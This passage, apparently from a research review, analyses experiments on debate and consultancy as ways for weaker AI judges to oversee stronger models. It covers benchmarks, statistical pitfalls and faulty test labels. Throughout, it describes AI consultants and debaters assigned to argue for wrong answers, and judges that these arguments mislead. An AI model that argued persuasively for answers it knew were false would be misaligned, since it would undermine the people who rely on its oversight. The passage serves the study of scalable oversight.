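The AI judge's low score under consultancy may have a separate cause, which is that it believed most consultants whether or not they were honest. Half of the consultants defended the right answer, so the accuracy formula from the previous section becomes (*s* + 1 − *f*) ÷ 2, where *s* is how often the judge believed an honest consultant and *f* is how often it believed a dishonest one. An accuracy of 54% means that *s* was only 8 points higher than *f*. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says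 that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which would put *s* near 94% and *f* near 86%. Much of debate's 22-point lead may therefore reflect this judge's gullibility under consultancy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but the protocols still differed. Judge accuracy rose as debaters learned to win, while they found no such relationship for consultants.

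### How much of the gap a protocol closes

The scores in the table have different baselines and ceilings, which makes them awkward to compare. Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered, taken from earlier work on training strong models with weak supervision:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − naive) ÷ (expert − naive).

"Naive" is again the accuracy of the unaided judge, and "expert" is the accuracy of a judge who can read the story. A protocol that leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged scores 0, and one that makes the judge as accurate as the expert scores 1. For the AI judge, debate scored (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.63, which means it closed about 63% of the gap. Consultancy scored (54 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.13.

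The share of the gap that debate recovered depends on how well human experts would score, which Khan and colleagues didn't test. They expected experts to score at least 89%, the accuracy Pang and colleagues had measured. If experts score 89%, debate recovered 28 of 29 percentage points, or 97% of the gap. If they score 95%, it recovered 28 of 35, or 80%. The judges' accuracy is the same in both cases, but the first figure suggests that debate had almost nothing left to gain.

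Errors in the scores matter more as the gap shrinks. If the protocol's score is off by 2 points, performance gap recovered is off by 2 divided by the gap, which is about 0.04 for a gap of 44.5 points but 0.5 for a gap of 4 points. Suppose the naive judge scores 90%, the expert 94% and the protocol 92%, so that the protocol recovers half of the gap. On 200 questions, a 2-point error is four verdicts, enough to make the protocol appear to recover all of the gap or none of it. Errors in the other two scores can distort the result even more, because they change the denominator. If the expert happens to score the same as the naive judge, the measure is undefined. If the expert scores slightly lower, the denominator is negative, and a protocol that beats the naive judge gets a negative result. The raw scores and the size of the gap are therefore more informative than the ratio on a nearly saturated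 benchmark.

Hiding the text from the judge doesn't guarantee a large gap between its unaided accuracy and the ceiling. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a similar experiment in which versions of Claude 2 argued and judged. On 500 QuALITY questions, a judge that saw neither the story nor a debate was right 67% of the time. With debate the judge scored 73%, rising to 78% after further training of both debater and judge. If the ceiling was about 92.5%, as for GPT-4 Turbo, the gap was only about 25 points.

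The update doesn't establish why the unaided judge did so well. The wording of the answers may have contained clues, or the model may have known some of the stories. Michael and colleagues warn that most of the texts they used are in the public domain and were probably in language models' training data. An AI judge may therefore already know a story that the experimenter withholds from it, so experimenters have to measure the unaided baseline for each judge.

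### Better judgement or better retrieval

A judge who can't see the story mainly lacks facts. Debate might score well in these experiments because it gives the judge the right passages, without making the judge any better at weighing an argument. If so, the room for improvement created by hiding the story would measure how well a protocol retrieves evidence.

Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge either the debaters' quotations without their arguments, the arguments without quotations, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. The arguments evidently helped the side defending the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When humans misjudged a debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages, which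 contributed to 67% of these errors.

The objection that evidence from the text drives the results is therefore largely right, but the amount of text retrieved can't explain why debate beat consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more new material per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), and their sessions lasted longer. Judges were more accurate under debate even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% under consultancy. The protocols differed in who selected the passages. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters, while a debater who does this has an opponent looking for it.

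This is a useful property for overseeing an AI that has read far more than the judge could. But success on QuALITY is weak evidence that a critic can improve the judge's reasoning. The critic has to do that in cases like the tree-building program in the first section, where the judge had all the relevant material and still overlooked the error.

Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden text, without success. When GPT-4 both argued and judged on ten benchmarks, debate did worse than the best method using a single copy of the model on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-4 alone already scored above 70% on these benchmarks, so the researchers turned to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which it scored below 40%. They reported informally that the debaters knew too little about these questions to build a persuasive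 case. Having the weaker Claude 2 judge GPT-4's debates didn't help either, which the researchers attributed to Claude 2's limited ability to reason about the arguments.

These were exploratory tests with prompted models, and they don't show that debate needs hidden text. Michael reported in a talk that Google DeepMind's experiments also produced no positive results for debate on tasks such as GPQA, where the judge is a weaker model and there is no text to hide. By 2026 the models were much stronger, and Elasky and colleagues found gains for some judges who could see the whole answer.

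## Nine tasks with different judge baselines

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in a single experiment on tasks with and without text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy with assigned roles on both kinds of task. It also beat a judge working alone on the tasks with hidden text, but it brought little or no improvement over that judge on the others.

The researchers set up nine tasks of 128 questions each and turned every question into a choice between one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, made the arguments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's small Gemma 7B.

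In three of the tasks, the judge couldn't see a text, but needed it more in some tasks than in others. QuALITY questions are hard to answer without the story. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, which a language model may be able to answer without seeing the article. The third task used GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer.

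In five other tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These were GPQA without the explanations, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). The ninth task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it, because the other models couldn't process images.

The difficulty of such a test also depends on where the wrong answers come from. GSM8K has no wrong options, so the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem, then paired one that gave the right result with one that didn't. If all 32 programs were right, the problem couldn't be used, so this method tends to exclude the easiest problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro also served as a judge, where it had to spot its own mistakes.

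### Debate against a judge working alone

The consultant or the two debaters argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Each judge also chose between the two answers without seeing any arguments, which is the judge baseline in the table below. The table gives the results for the eight tasks without images.

| Judge | Debate compared with the unaided judge, text hidden | Debate compared with the unaided judge, no hidden text |
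|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

On the image questions, debate and the unaided judge did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges on the tasks without hidden text. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no extra knowledge or skill to pass on. Of the two most informative judges, one improved significantly with debate and the other did not. The significant result is fairly weak evidence. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, and the four tests were independent, at least one test would still reach *p* = 0.037 about 14% of the time.

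On the five text tasks without hidden information, the experiment is better at ruling out a large benefit from debate than a small one, which it could easily have missed. These tasks contain 640 questions in total. If debate changed whether the judge was right on 20% of them, the minimum detectable effect would be about 2.8 × √(0.20 ÷ 640) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points. For a single task with 128 questions, it would be 11 points.

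On the tasks that hid a text from the judge, the researchers also tested each judge with access to the text. All four judges, including Gemma 7B, did best when they could read it, so saturation doesn't explain why debate failed to match that performance.

The judges' training may have put debate at a disadvantage. Developers usually train and test models on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are less familiar with judging debates. Some mistaken verdicts fit this explanation. The researchers read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't make use of it. A better judge would help with these logic puzzles, but it couldn't do much about ambiguous questions, which appeared in six of 12 misjudged debates on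 TruthfulQA.

### How assigned roles make room for debate to win

Debate beat consultancy more consistently than it beat the unaided judge. The evidence is less clear on the image questions. The paper's main text calls consultancy significantly worse on this task, but its appendix lists the task as an exception to the low *p*-values it reports for debate against consultancy.

Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge. Suppose a judge working alone picks the right answer 80% of the time, an honest consultant raises this to 90%, and a dishonest one lowers it to 50%. If half of the consultants have to defend the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy under consultancy is 70%. A debate that leaves the judge's accuracy at 80% then beats consultancy by 10 percentage points.

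Kenton and colleagues ran two consultancies on every question, one for each answer, so half of the consultancies, 128 per task, defended a wrong answer. This design gives the judge errors to catch even if Gemini 1.5 Pro, the consultant, could solve every problem in a dataset.

Assigned roles make up for the shortage of wrong answers when a dataset is saturated for the stronger AI, so experiments can still use that dataset. However, it still has to be difficult for the judge.

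### When the AI chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also analysed open roles, without running any new consultancies or debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly to find the answer it would choose to defend. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched this choice. For open debate, they used the existing debates and labelled the debater with the matching answer as the protagonist.

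The AI chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the text questions without it and 71% of the image questions. Per 128 questions, that is about 15, 20 and 37 wrong answers, respectively.

Switching to open roles changes the consultancy score but hardly affects the debate score. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, whichever is called the protagonist. A consultant that can choose its answer will usually choose the right one, so the judge is misled less often. The table shows how this would affect the invented judge from the previous example.

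| Who chooses the answer | Consultant is right | Wrong answers per 128 consultancies | Invented judge under consultancy | Invented judge under debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 50% | 64 | 70% | 80% |
| AI, image questions | 71% | 37 | 78% | 80% |
| AI, no hidden text | 84% | 20 | 84% | 80% |
| AI, hidden text | 88% | 15 | 85% | 80% |

Debate goes from 10 points ahead to 5 points behind, although the way the judge responds to honest and dishonest arguments does not change. In this example, the two protocols score the same when the AI is right 75% of the time.

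With open roles, judges were more accurate under consultancy than under debate on tasks that hid a text from them. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and weaker judges did better under consultancy. Much of these judges' accuracy came from the consultant. An early version of the results showed weak judges doing worse in open consultancy than if they had simply trusted the consultant. When a reader pointed this out, the researchers found that their code had used the judge's answer to choose the consultant's side. After the correction, weak judges were about as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own.

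But average accuracy hides debate's main advantage. When the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to reject it after a debate than after a consultancy, though they did somewhat worse after a debate when the AI had chosen correctly. With so many right answers, the small loss on right answers could outweigh the large gain on wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues argue that the wrong answers matter most for training, because a judge that approves them teaches the AI to repeat its mistakes.

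There are also too few wrong answers to measure this advantage precisely. Suppose, as with the invented judge, that debate raises the share of wrong answers the judge catches from 50% to 80%, and that the two protocols lead to different verdicts on half of the wrong answers. With 15 wrong answers, the minimum detectable effect is about 51 points, so an experiment on one hidden-text task would probably miss this 30-point improvement. Combining the three tasks gives about 46 wrong answers and lowers the minimum detectable effect to 29 points.

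The wrong answers an AI chooses differ from those an experimenter assigns. Judges were about equally accurate in open and assigned consultancy when the consultant defended the right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the AI makes its own mistakes on harder-than-average questions, whereas an assigned wrong answer can fall on any question. For example, a judge can easily catch a consultant assigned a wrong answer to a simple sum, but the consultant would not have chosen that answer itself.

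The consultant's sincerity may also matter. Companies train models such as Gemini to be honest, and the researchers note that this may make them worse at defending answers they know to be wrong. An AI that is sincerely mistaken doesn't have this problem. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the difficulty of the questions, because both apply to the same consultancies. Either way, assigned roles produce many errors that are easier to catch than the ones a judge would face in practice, while open roles produce realistic errors but too few.

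### Is consultancy a fair baseline?

Researchers who assign answers at random do so for two reasons. Assigned consultancy is a worst case, and debate has little to offer if it can't beat even that. Random assignment also starts both protocols from the same point, where the judge gains nothing by deferring to the AI, so any useful information a protocol provides is easier to see.

One objection to the consultancy baseline is that it is too easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that consultancy rewarded honesty less than a judge that heard no arguments, and called it "an especially weak protocol". Kenton and colleagues agree that their own consultancy baseline was probably weak. They write that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the unaided judge, or even a score as high as that of a judge who can read the hidden text, and they found neither. Two years later, *Human-LLM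 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still qualifies debate's lead over consultancy, reporting it for the case in which the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Some critics would use open consultancy instead. They argue that an AI trained to be as convincing as possible will choose whichever answer is easier to defend. If the truth is usually easier to defend, the AI will tell the truth even if it would prefer to deceive the judge. Open consultancy may also suit problems that require a long calculation. A consultant that is free to choose can do the calculation first and defend the result, while one with an assigned answer may have to argue against the result of its own calculation.

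Khan, who led the experiments with more persuasive debaters, rejects the assumption that a judge who hears only one argument will find a true one more convincing than a false one. In his example, an expert could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson who heard only one might accept either. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to reject one, so how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol.

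The two sides disagree about how often a judge believes a lone consultant who is right and how often a judge believes one who is wrong. Both rates can be measured. In open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced in both cases, which supports Khan's concern. But the wrong answers came from unusually hard questions, and nobody had trained the consultants to persuade, so the result doesn't show which answers an AI would choose after such training. Whichever side is right, the unaided judge is a useful comparison because it shows whether a protocol adds anything to what the judge already knows.

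### A second test on mathematics problems

The experiments on *QuALITY* by Khan's team had suggested that more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues tested this by having models of different strength debate each other and giving them chess-style ratings based on how often they won. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when a text was hidden from the judge. On the tasks without hidden text, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. This may be because the judge depends less on the debaters when it has the same information as they do.

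Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) reported a similar test a month later in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated a wrong answer with a false proof for each of 100 GSM8K problems, which turned every problem into a choice between two answers. Seven models debated, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 7B to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o served as judges. Each judge answered under three conditions: alone, after a consultancy, and after a debate in which each side spoke once.

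Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judge more accurate. Some judges seemed to favour debaters similar to themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, for instance, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the Llama 2 13B debater. A debater's win rate on these problems therefore depends partly on which model is judging, so it is a less reliable measure of skill.

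Because the two experiments agree, the first result is less likely to be peculiar to Google's models or to one set of prompts. But Panickssery and colleagues used only 100 problems. If debate changed whether a judge was right on 20% of them, the minimum detectable effect for that judge and one debater would be about 12.5 percentage points. The problems may also have been too easy for some of the judges. On GSM8K, faulty questions outnumber the errors reported for leading models, so GPT-4o probably needed little help from a debater.

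Neither experiment trained its models to debate, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the results don't show that debate is useless without hidden text. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments from 2026 on code and logic, in which debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether the proposed answer was right.

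## Coding tasks and visual puzzles: the February 2026 experiment

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and visual puzzles, letting the AIs choose which answers to defend. In most comparisons, judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako partly blamed saturation, arguing that the programming tasks were so easy for the stronger model that no protocol could do much better than the others. Their results support this argument only in part. Three months later they gave another explanation, which was that many of the programming tasks had faulty tests or unclear instructions.

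### Two datasets and seven formats

The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench+, the researchers' repaired version of BigCodeBench. The original has 1,140 Python tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *BigCodeBench* page. One is to write a function that generates random ages for a department's employees and returns the mean, median and most common values.

The puzzles came from ARC-AGI. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

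OpenAI's GPT-5-mini argued with a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B argued with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The two datasets differed greatly in difficulty, as shown by how often both proposers answered correctly.

| Arguing model | Coding tasks, both proposers right | Puzzles, both proposers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 6% |

The experiment tested two debate formats. With two proposers, each AI wrote its own solution, and the judge gave a separate verdict on each. With one proposer, the other AI acted as a critic. Each debate format had a matching form of consultancy, in which the AIs defended their solutions without any exchange between them, and a matching baseline, in which the judge saw the solutions but no speeches. In the seventh format, the judge model solved the task itself.

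The AIs wrote their solutions first and then gave two rounds of speeches. They wrote their speeches at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's first speech until the second round.

Two copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, which limits what they can usefully debate. A debate between two proposers should help most when exactly one is right. GPT-5-mini's reported success rate on the coding tasks was close to 84%. If that figure applies to each proposer, exactly one was right in only about 4% of coding rounds, and both were wrong in about 14%. On the puzzles, GPT-5-mini was right 44–48% of the time, which by the same reasoning means that exactly one proposer was right in at most about 8% of rounds.

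### Eleven losses, four ties and one win

The experiment had 16 conditions, which combined two datasets, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and two ways of choosing speeches. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied in 4 and did better in 1. In the eight conditions with two proposers, debate was significantly worse in six and never significantly better.

In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well as judges who also read speeches. On the coding tasks, they were significantly more accurate than judges in either debate format (*p* < 0.001). On the puzzles, they matched the better of debate and consultancy. Judges did better when they saw the stronger model's solution than when they had to solve the task themselves, but the speeches added no measurable benefit.

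The worst result came from the coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% under consultancy and 90% under debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were correct 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. The debate speeches changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. If the other changes were all improvements, debate lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points (0.21 × (0.76 − 0.24)).

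Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges. In their account, a judge that sees two confident AIs answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right. Preliminary data also suggested that the judges tended to declare both solutions correct, whatever the AIs had argued. If so, training the judge would help more than training the debaters.

The format may have encouraged this. The researchers later abandoned debates between two proposers because, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains, neither AI has an incentive to engage with the other when the judge evaluates each only on its own solution. Two wrong debaters could both win, so neither gained anything by exposing the other's mistake. The 90% false positive rate is therefore evidence against this form of debate, but much weaker evidence against debate with a critic.

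### Choosing the best of four speeches

In half of the conditions, the AIs used best-of-4 selection, in which an AI wrote four versions of a speech and the judge received the highest-scoring one. The solutions stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the speeches. Khan's team had used a similar method with 16 versions to make their debaters more persuasive.

Debate's only win came from this method, on puzzles with a single GPT-5-mini proposer.

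| Puzzles, one GPT-5-mini proposer | One speech written | Best of four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy under debate | 72.6% | 80.1% | +7.5 points |
| Judge's accuracy under consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 points |
| Debate's lead | −5.4 points | +5.1 points | +10.5 points |

The bottom right figure is a difference in differences: the gain from better speeches under debate minus the gain under consultancy. The equivalent figure for Qwen3-8B was 8.8 points, and both were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Across all the puzzle conditions, best-of-4 raised accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 points under debate, while its effect under consultancy ranged from −3.0 to +0.4 points.

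On the coding tasks with one proposer, best-of-4 helped consultancy slightly more than it helped debate, by 1.9 points for GPT-5-mini and 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B. Both differences were significant, but none of the four comparisons with two proposers showed a significant difference.

In the condition that debate won, better speeches mainly helped the judge reject wrong answers. Its false positive rate under debate fell by 14.7 points. Since about 54% of the proposed answers were wrong, that drop alone would raise accuracy by about 0.54 × 14.7 ≈ 7.9 points, close to the actual gain of 7.5. The judge must therefore have accepted right answers about as often as before, which means it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

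If 84% of the answers had been right, as on the coding tasks, the same 14.7-point fall in the false positive rate would have raised accuracy by only about 2.4 points (0.16 × 14.7).

However, more than half of debate's 5.1-point lead came from consultancy getting worse. Had consultancy stayed at 78.0%, debate would have led by 2.1 points. The decline is also hard to explain. The false positive rate under consultancy stayed flat, so the share of right answers that the judge accepted must have fallen by about 6 or 7 points, even though better speeches defending those answers should have raised it. Some of this may be chance. Even if the two protocols were equally good everywhere, 16 independent tests would produce at least one win for debate at *p* < 0.01 about 8% of the time.

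Elasky and Nakasako took the result as a hint that reinforcement learning might improve debaters, but they called this speculative. Training could improve the solutions, which selecting among finished speeches can't do.

### Better answers but worse verdicts

The questions were also divided into difficulty tiers. On the hardest questions, which the arguing models mostly failed, debate with one proposer led consultancy by 18.4 points in "answer accuracy" (*p* < 0.001). But consultancy led in verdict accuracy in every tier, and it also led in answer accuracy on the medium and easy questions.

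Elasky and Nakasako's post doesn't define answer accuracy. The term most naturally means the share of proposed answers that are right, the *p* in the accuracy formula. Verdict accuracy depends on both *p* and how the judge treats right and wrong answers, so one measure can rise while the other falls.

This can happen even if the judge is equally good under both protocols. Suppose that on hard questions the judge accepts 60% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If 10% of the answers are right under consultancy, verdict accuracy is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 87%. If debate raises the share of right answers by 18.4 points to 28.4%, verdict accuracy drops to 0.284 × 0.60 + 0.716 × 0.90 ≈ 81.5%. Accuracy drops because the judge is better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, and debate produces fewer wrong answers.

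Consultancy's lead in verdict accuracy on the hardest questions could therefore result from worse answers. Reporting each tier's false positive rate and share of right answers accepted would show whether it did.

The 18.4-point lead is also difficult to interpret because the critic couldn't have improved the proposer's solution. The proposer wrote it before the critic spoke, and the speeches that followed didn't change it. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that the critic forces the proposer to deal with possible flaws. The proposers may have written different solutions for debate and consultancy, perhaps because the prompts differed. If the same solutions were also used to sort the questions into tiers, the sorting could have created part of the gap. In any case, a higher share of right answers is not evidence of better oversight.

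### How much saturation explains

Elasky and Nakasako argue that GPT-5-mini scored so close to the ceiling on the coding tasks that the formats could not differ much. They consider the puzzles more informative about debate's potential because the models failed more often on them.

The argument holds for gains from catching errors. Suppose 16% of the proposed programs were wrong and the judge, without any speeches, accepted 30% of those. These mistakes would make up 0.16 × 0.30 = 4.8% of all verdicts, so even a perfect critic could add only 4.8 percentage points to accuracy by exposing wrong programs.

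When a benchmark is near its ceiling, a protocol has little room to improve accuracy but much more room to lower it. In this experiment, a protocol that led the judge to accept every wrong program would have lowered accuracy by 0.16 × 0.70 = 11.2 points. Raising the false positive rate from consultancy's 39% to debate's 90% lowers accuracy by about 8 points.

Saturation leaves fewer wrong answers to count, which makes the false positive rate less precise, but detecting a difference as large as 51 points doesn't take much precision. If the two protocols led to different verdicts on 60% of the wrong programs, about 18 wrong programs would be enough (2.8² × 0.60 ÷ 0.51² ≈ 18). The 10-point improvement in the earlier example needed about 157.

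On the coding tasks, the experiment was precise enough to detect the 1.9-point difference in how much best-of-4 helped the two protocols, so it would probably have detected a benefit from debate of about 2 points. With 16% of the programs wrong, a 2-point gain in accuracy requires the false positive rate to fall by about 12 points. Saturation could have hidden an improvement smaller than 2 points, but it can't explain why debate did significantly worse.

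A high solve rate can make a protocol lose even when it catches more errors, as Kenton and colleagues' results with open roles suggested. In the worst coding condition, debate instead made the judge accept many more wrong programs, which would not be an improvement at any proportion of right to wrong programs.

Saturation was not the main problem for debate, which needed good enough arguments even when the questions were difficult. With GPT-5-mini on the puzzles, roughly half of the answers were wrong, which is close to ideal for comparing protocols. But with ordinary speeches and one proposer, the judge was 5.4 points less accurate under debate than under consultancy. Debate overtook consultancy only when the AIs could choose among four speeches.

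The Qwen puzzles are less useful because both proposers were right in only 6% of rounds, so a judge could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Qwen3-8B's gain from best-of-4 on the puzzles could come from rejecting more answers as well as from better judgement. The reported drop in false positives is consistent with either, and we can't distinguish them without knowing the share of right answers accepted.

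Saturation could plausibly explain why debate showed no small benefit on GPT-5-mini's coding tasks. It doesn't explain the large rise in accepted errors on the same tasks, or debate's losses on the puzzles. It also doesn't explain the earlier null results on *QuALITY*, where careful readers scored more than 15 points higher than the judges.

### Faulty tests and ambiguous instructions

Disagreements between the debaters often pointed to problems in the tasks. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had instructions that a programmer could reasonably read in more than one way. They repaired the tasks and released the result as BigCodeBench+ v0.1.0. The repairs raised the judge's verdict accuracy by 20–25 points, about four times debate's lead in the one condition it won.

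An increase this large is plausible. Correcting the tests can make a verdict that was counted as wrong count as right, and the two groups together make up 379 tasks, or 33% of the dataset, if no task had both problems.

In May 2026, the authors published a more thorough audit. Language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each task's specification, its tests, a reference solution and a debate about the task. They flagged 1,231 problems across 646 of the 1,140 tasks (57%).

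| Problem | Times found |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous specification | 552 |
| Faulty test | 358 |
| Test so weak that a trivial program passes | 243 |
| Specification that contradicts itself or misdescribes the input or output | 72 |
| Specification that gives away part of the solution | 6 |

The audit classed 927 of these problems as serious enough to affect whether a solution counts as correct. A further review improved another 122 tasks and excluded 4 that could not be repaired without changing the task itself. The result was BigCodeBench+ v1.0.0.

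One of the faulty tasks is to write a program that cleans up file names. Its test supplies three files whose names all become "txt" once the special characters are removed, and a program passes only if it produces three files called "txt". A folder can't hold three files with the same name, so a correct program adds something to each name to keep them apart. Both debaters wrote programs that did this, and the judge accepted both. Both programs failed the test, so the judge was wrongly recorded as having missed two errors.

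The figure of 646 is an estimate because language models did most of the flagging. Two checks suggest that the problems are real. The audit independently found nine of ten problems that users had already reported on the project's public issue tracker. The UK AI Security Institute had also listed three suspected bugs in 2024. In one, a test rejected a forecast because it was about 0.006 away from the expected value of 111. But neither check covers more than a handful of tasks. An ambiguous specification also doesn't necessarily produce a wrong label, since a model may happen to choose the reading that the tests enforce.

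### Which version produced which figure

The authors' February post and May paper differ on which dataset produced the 90% false positive rate. The post reports the rate for BigCodeBench+, but the paper says the experiment used "BCB v0.1.2". BCB stands for BigCodeBench, and the UK AI Security Institute's page confirms that v0.1.2 is a version number of the original dataset.

| Figure | Dataset |
|---|---|
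| 171 broken tests and 208 ambiguous specifications | Original BigCodeBench, before the first repair |
| Gain of 20–25 points in verdict accuracy | BigCodeBench+ v0.1.0 compared with the original |
| False positive rates of 30%, 39% and 90% | BigCodeBench+ according to the February post, the original v0.1.2 according to the May paper |
| 646 flagged tasks | Original BigCodeBench, before the repairs that led to BigCodeBench+ v1.0.0 |

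The difference matters because the May paper attributes the harm from debate to faulty tests and specifications. In the original dataset, 15% of the tasks had broken tests, and in 18% of rounds at least one of the GPT-5-mini proposers did not give a right answer. If the experiment used that dataset, broken tests alone could account for most of the apparent failures. If it used the repaired dataset, many of the faults had already been fixed.

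The solve rates fit the February account better, though they come from different models and so aren't conclusive. The UK AI Security Institute measured 55.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the original dataset, while Elasky and Nakasako report that two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model, were both right 67% of the time. Even the repaired dataset would still have had many faulty tasks. The first repair covered at most 379 tasks, so at least 267 of the 646 flagged later would have remained faulty.

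Faulty labels alone can't easily explain such a large gap between debate and consultancy, because both protocols used the same tests. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right programs under either protocol. Under consultancy, it accepted 39% of the programs marked wrong, so at most 0.39 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 41% of those were actually right. Under debate, it accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong. Even if 41% of them were mislabelled, it must have accepted at least about 87% of the programs that really were wrong.

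Faulty labels could explain more of the gap only if the judge treated the mislabelled programs differently under the two protocols, which is possible. Unclear instructions may have led the judge to reject a correct program before the debaters convinced it, rightly, that the program followed the instructions. Debate would then have worked as intended in some of the cases recorded as harm.

The May paper proposes a different mechanism, in which a critic gains by pointing out that the program will fail a broken test. But a judge that rejects the program for that reason agrees with the answer key, which lowers the recorded false positive rate. This mechanism could make a judge reject correct programs, but it can't explain why the judge accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong.

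Repeating the debates on BigCodeBench+ v1.0.0 would help to distinguish the effects of credulous judges from those of bad labels. The next experiment instead left out BigCodeBench because of its poor answer quality, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains. The experiment also left out ARC-AGI, the harder dataset in February, because the newer models solved nearly every puzzle that had a reliable answer.

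## Harder benchmarks and stronger judges: the May 2026 experiment

With BigCodeBench and ARC-AGI ruled out, Elasky and colleagues chose CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2, because most of the alternatives were also saturated or badly labelled. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, and made no measurable difference in the other two. When they gave the transcripts from one of the three winning pairings to a stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank by three quarters, although the questions, answers and speeches were the same.

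### Two datasets and five pairings

CodeContests+ contains problems from programming competitions, including the tree problem from the first section. Language models wrote its tests, which are better than the original tests at passing correct programs and failing wrong ones. The researchers took 1,000 problems and dropped those that timed out, which left 976. They also used the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. An answer to one of these puzzles counts as correct only if every cell of the grid is right.

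| Task | Model that argues | Model that judges | Arguing model's solve rate | Judge's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

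Between 26% and 40% of the proposed answers were therefore wrong, so a critic had plenty of errors to expose. Each code pairing produced more than 250 wrong programs, compared with only about 45 wrong grids for each puzzle pairing.

The main baseline was open consultancy. Debate added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model. Both formats had two rounds of speeches. In two shorter formats, the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's opening statement. The proposed answers were the same in every format, except in some of Gemini's consultancies.

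### Large gains in three pairings and none in two

| Pairing | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
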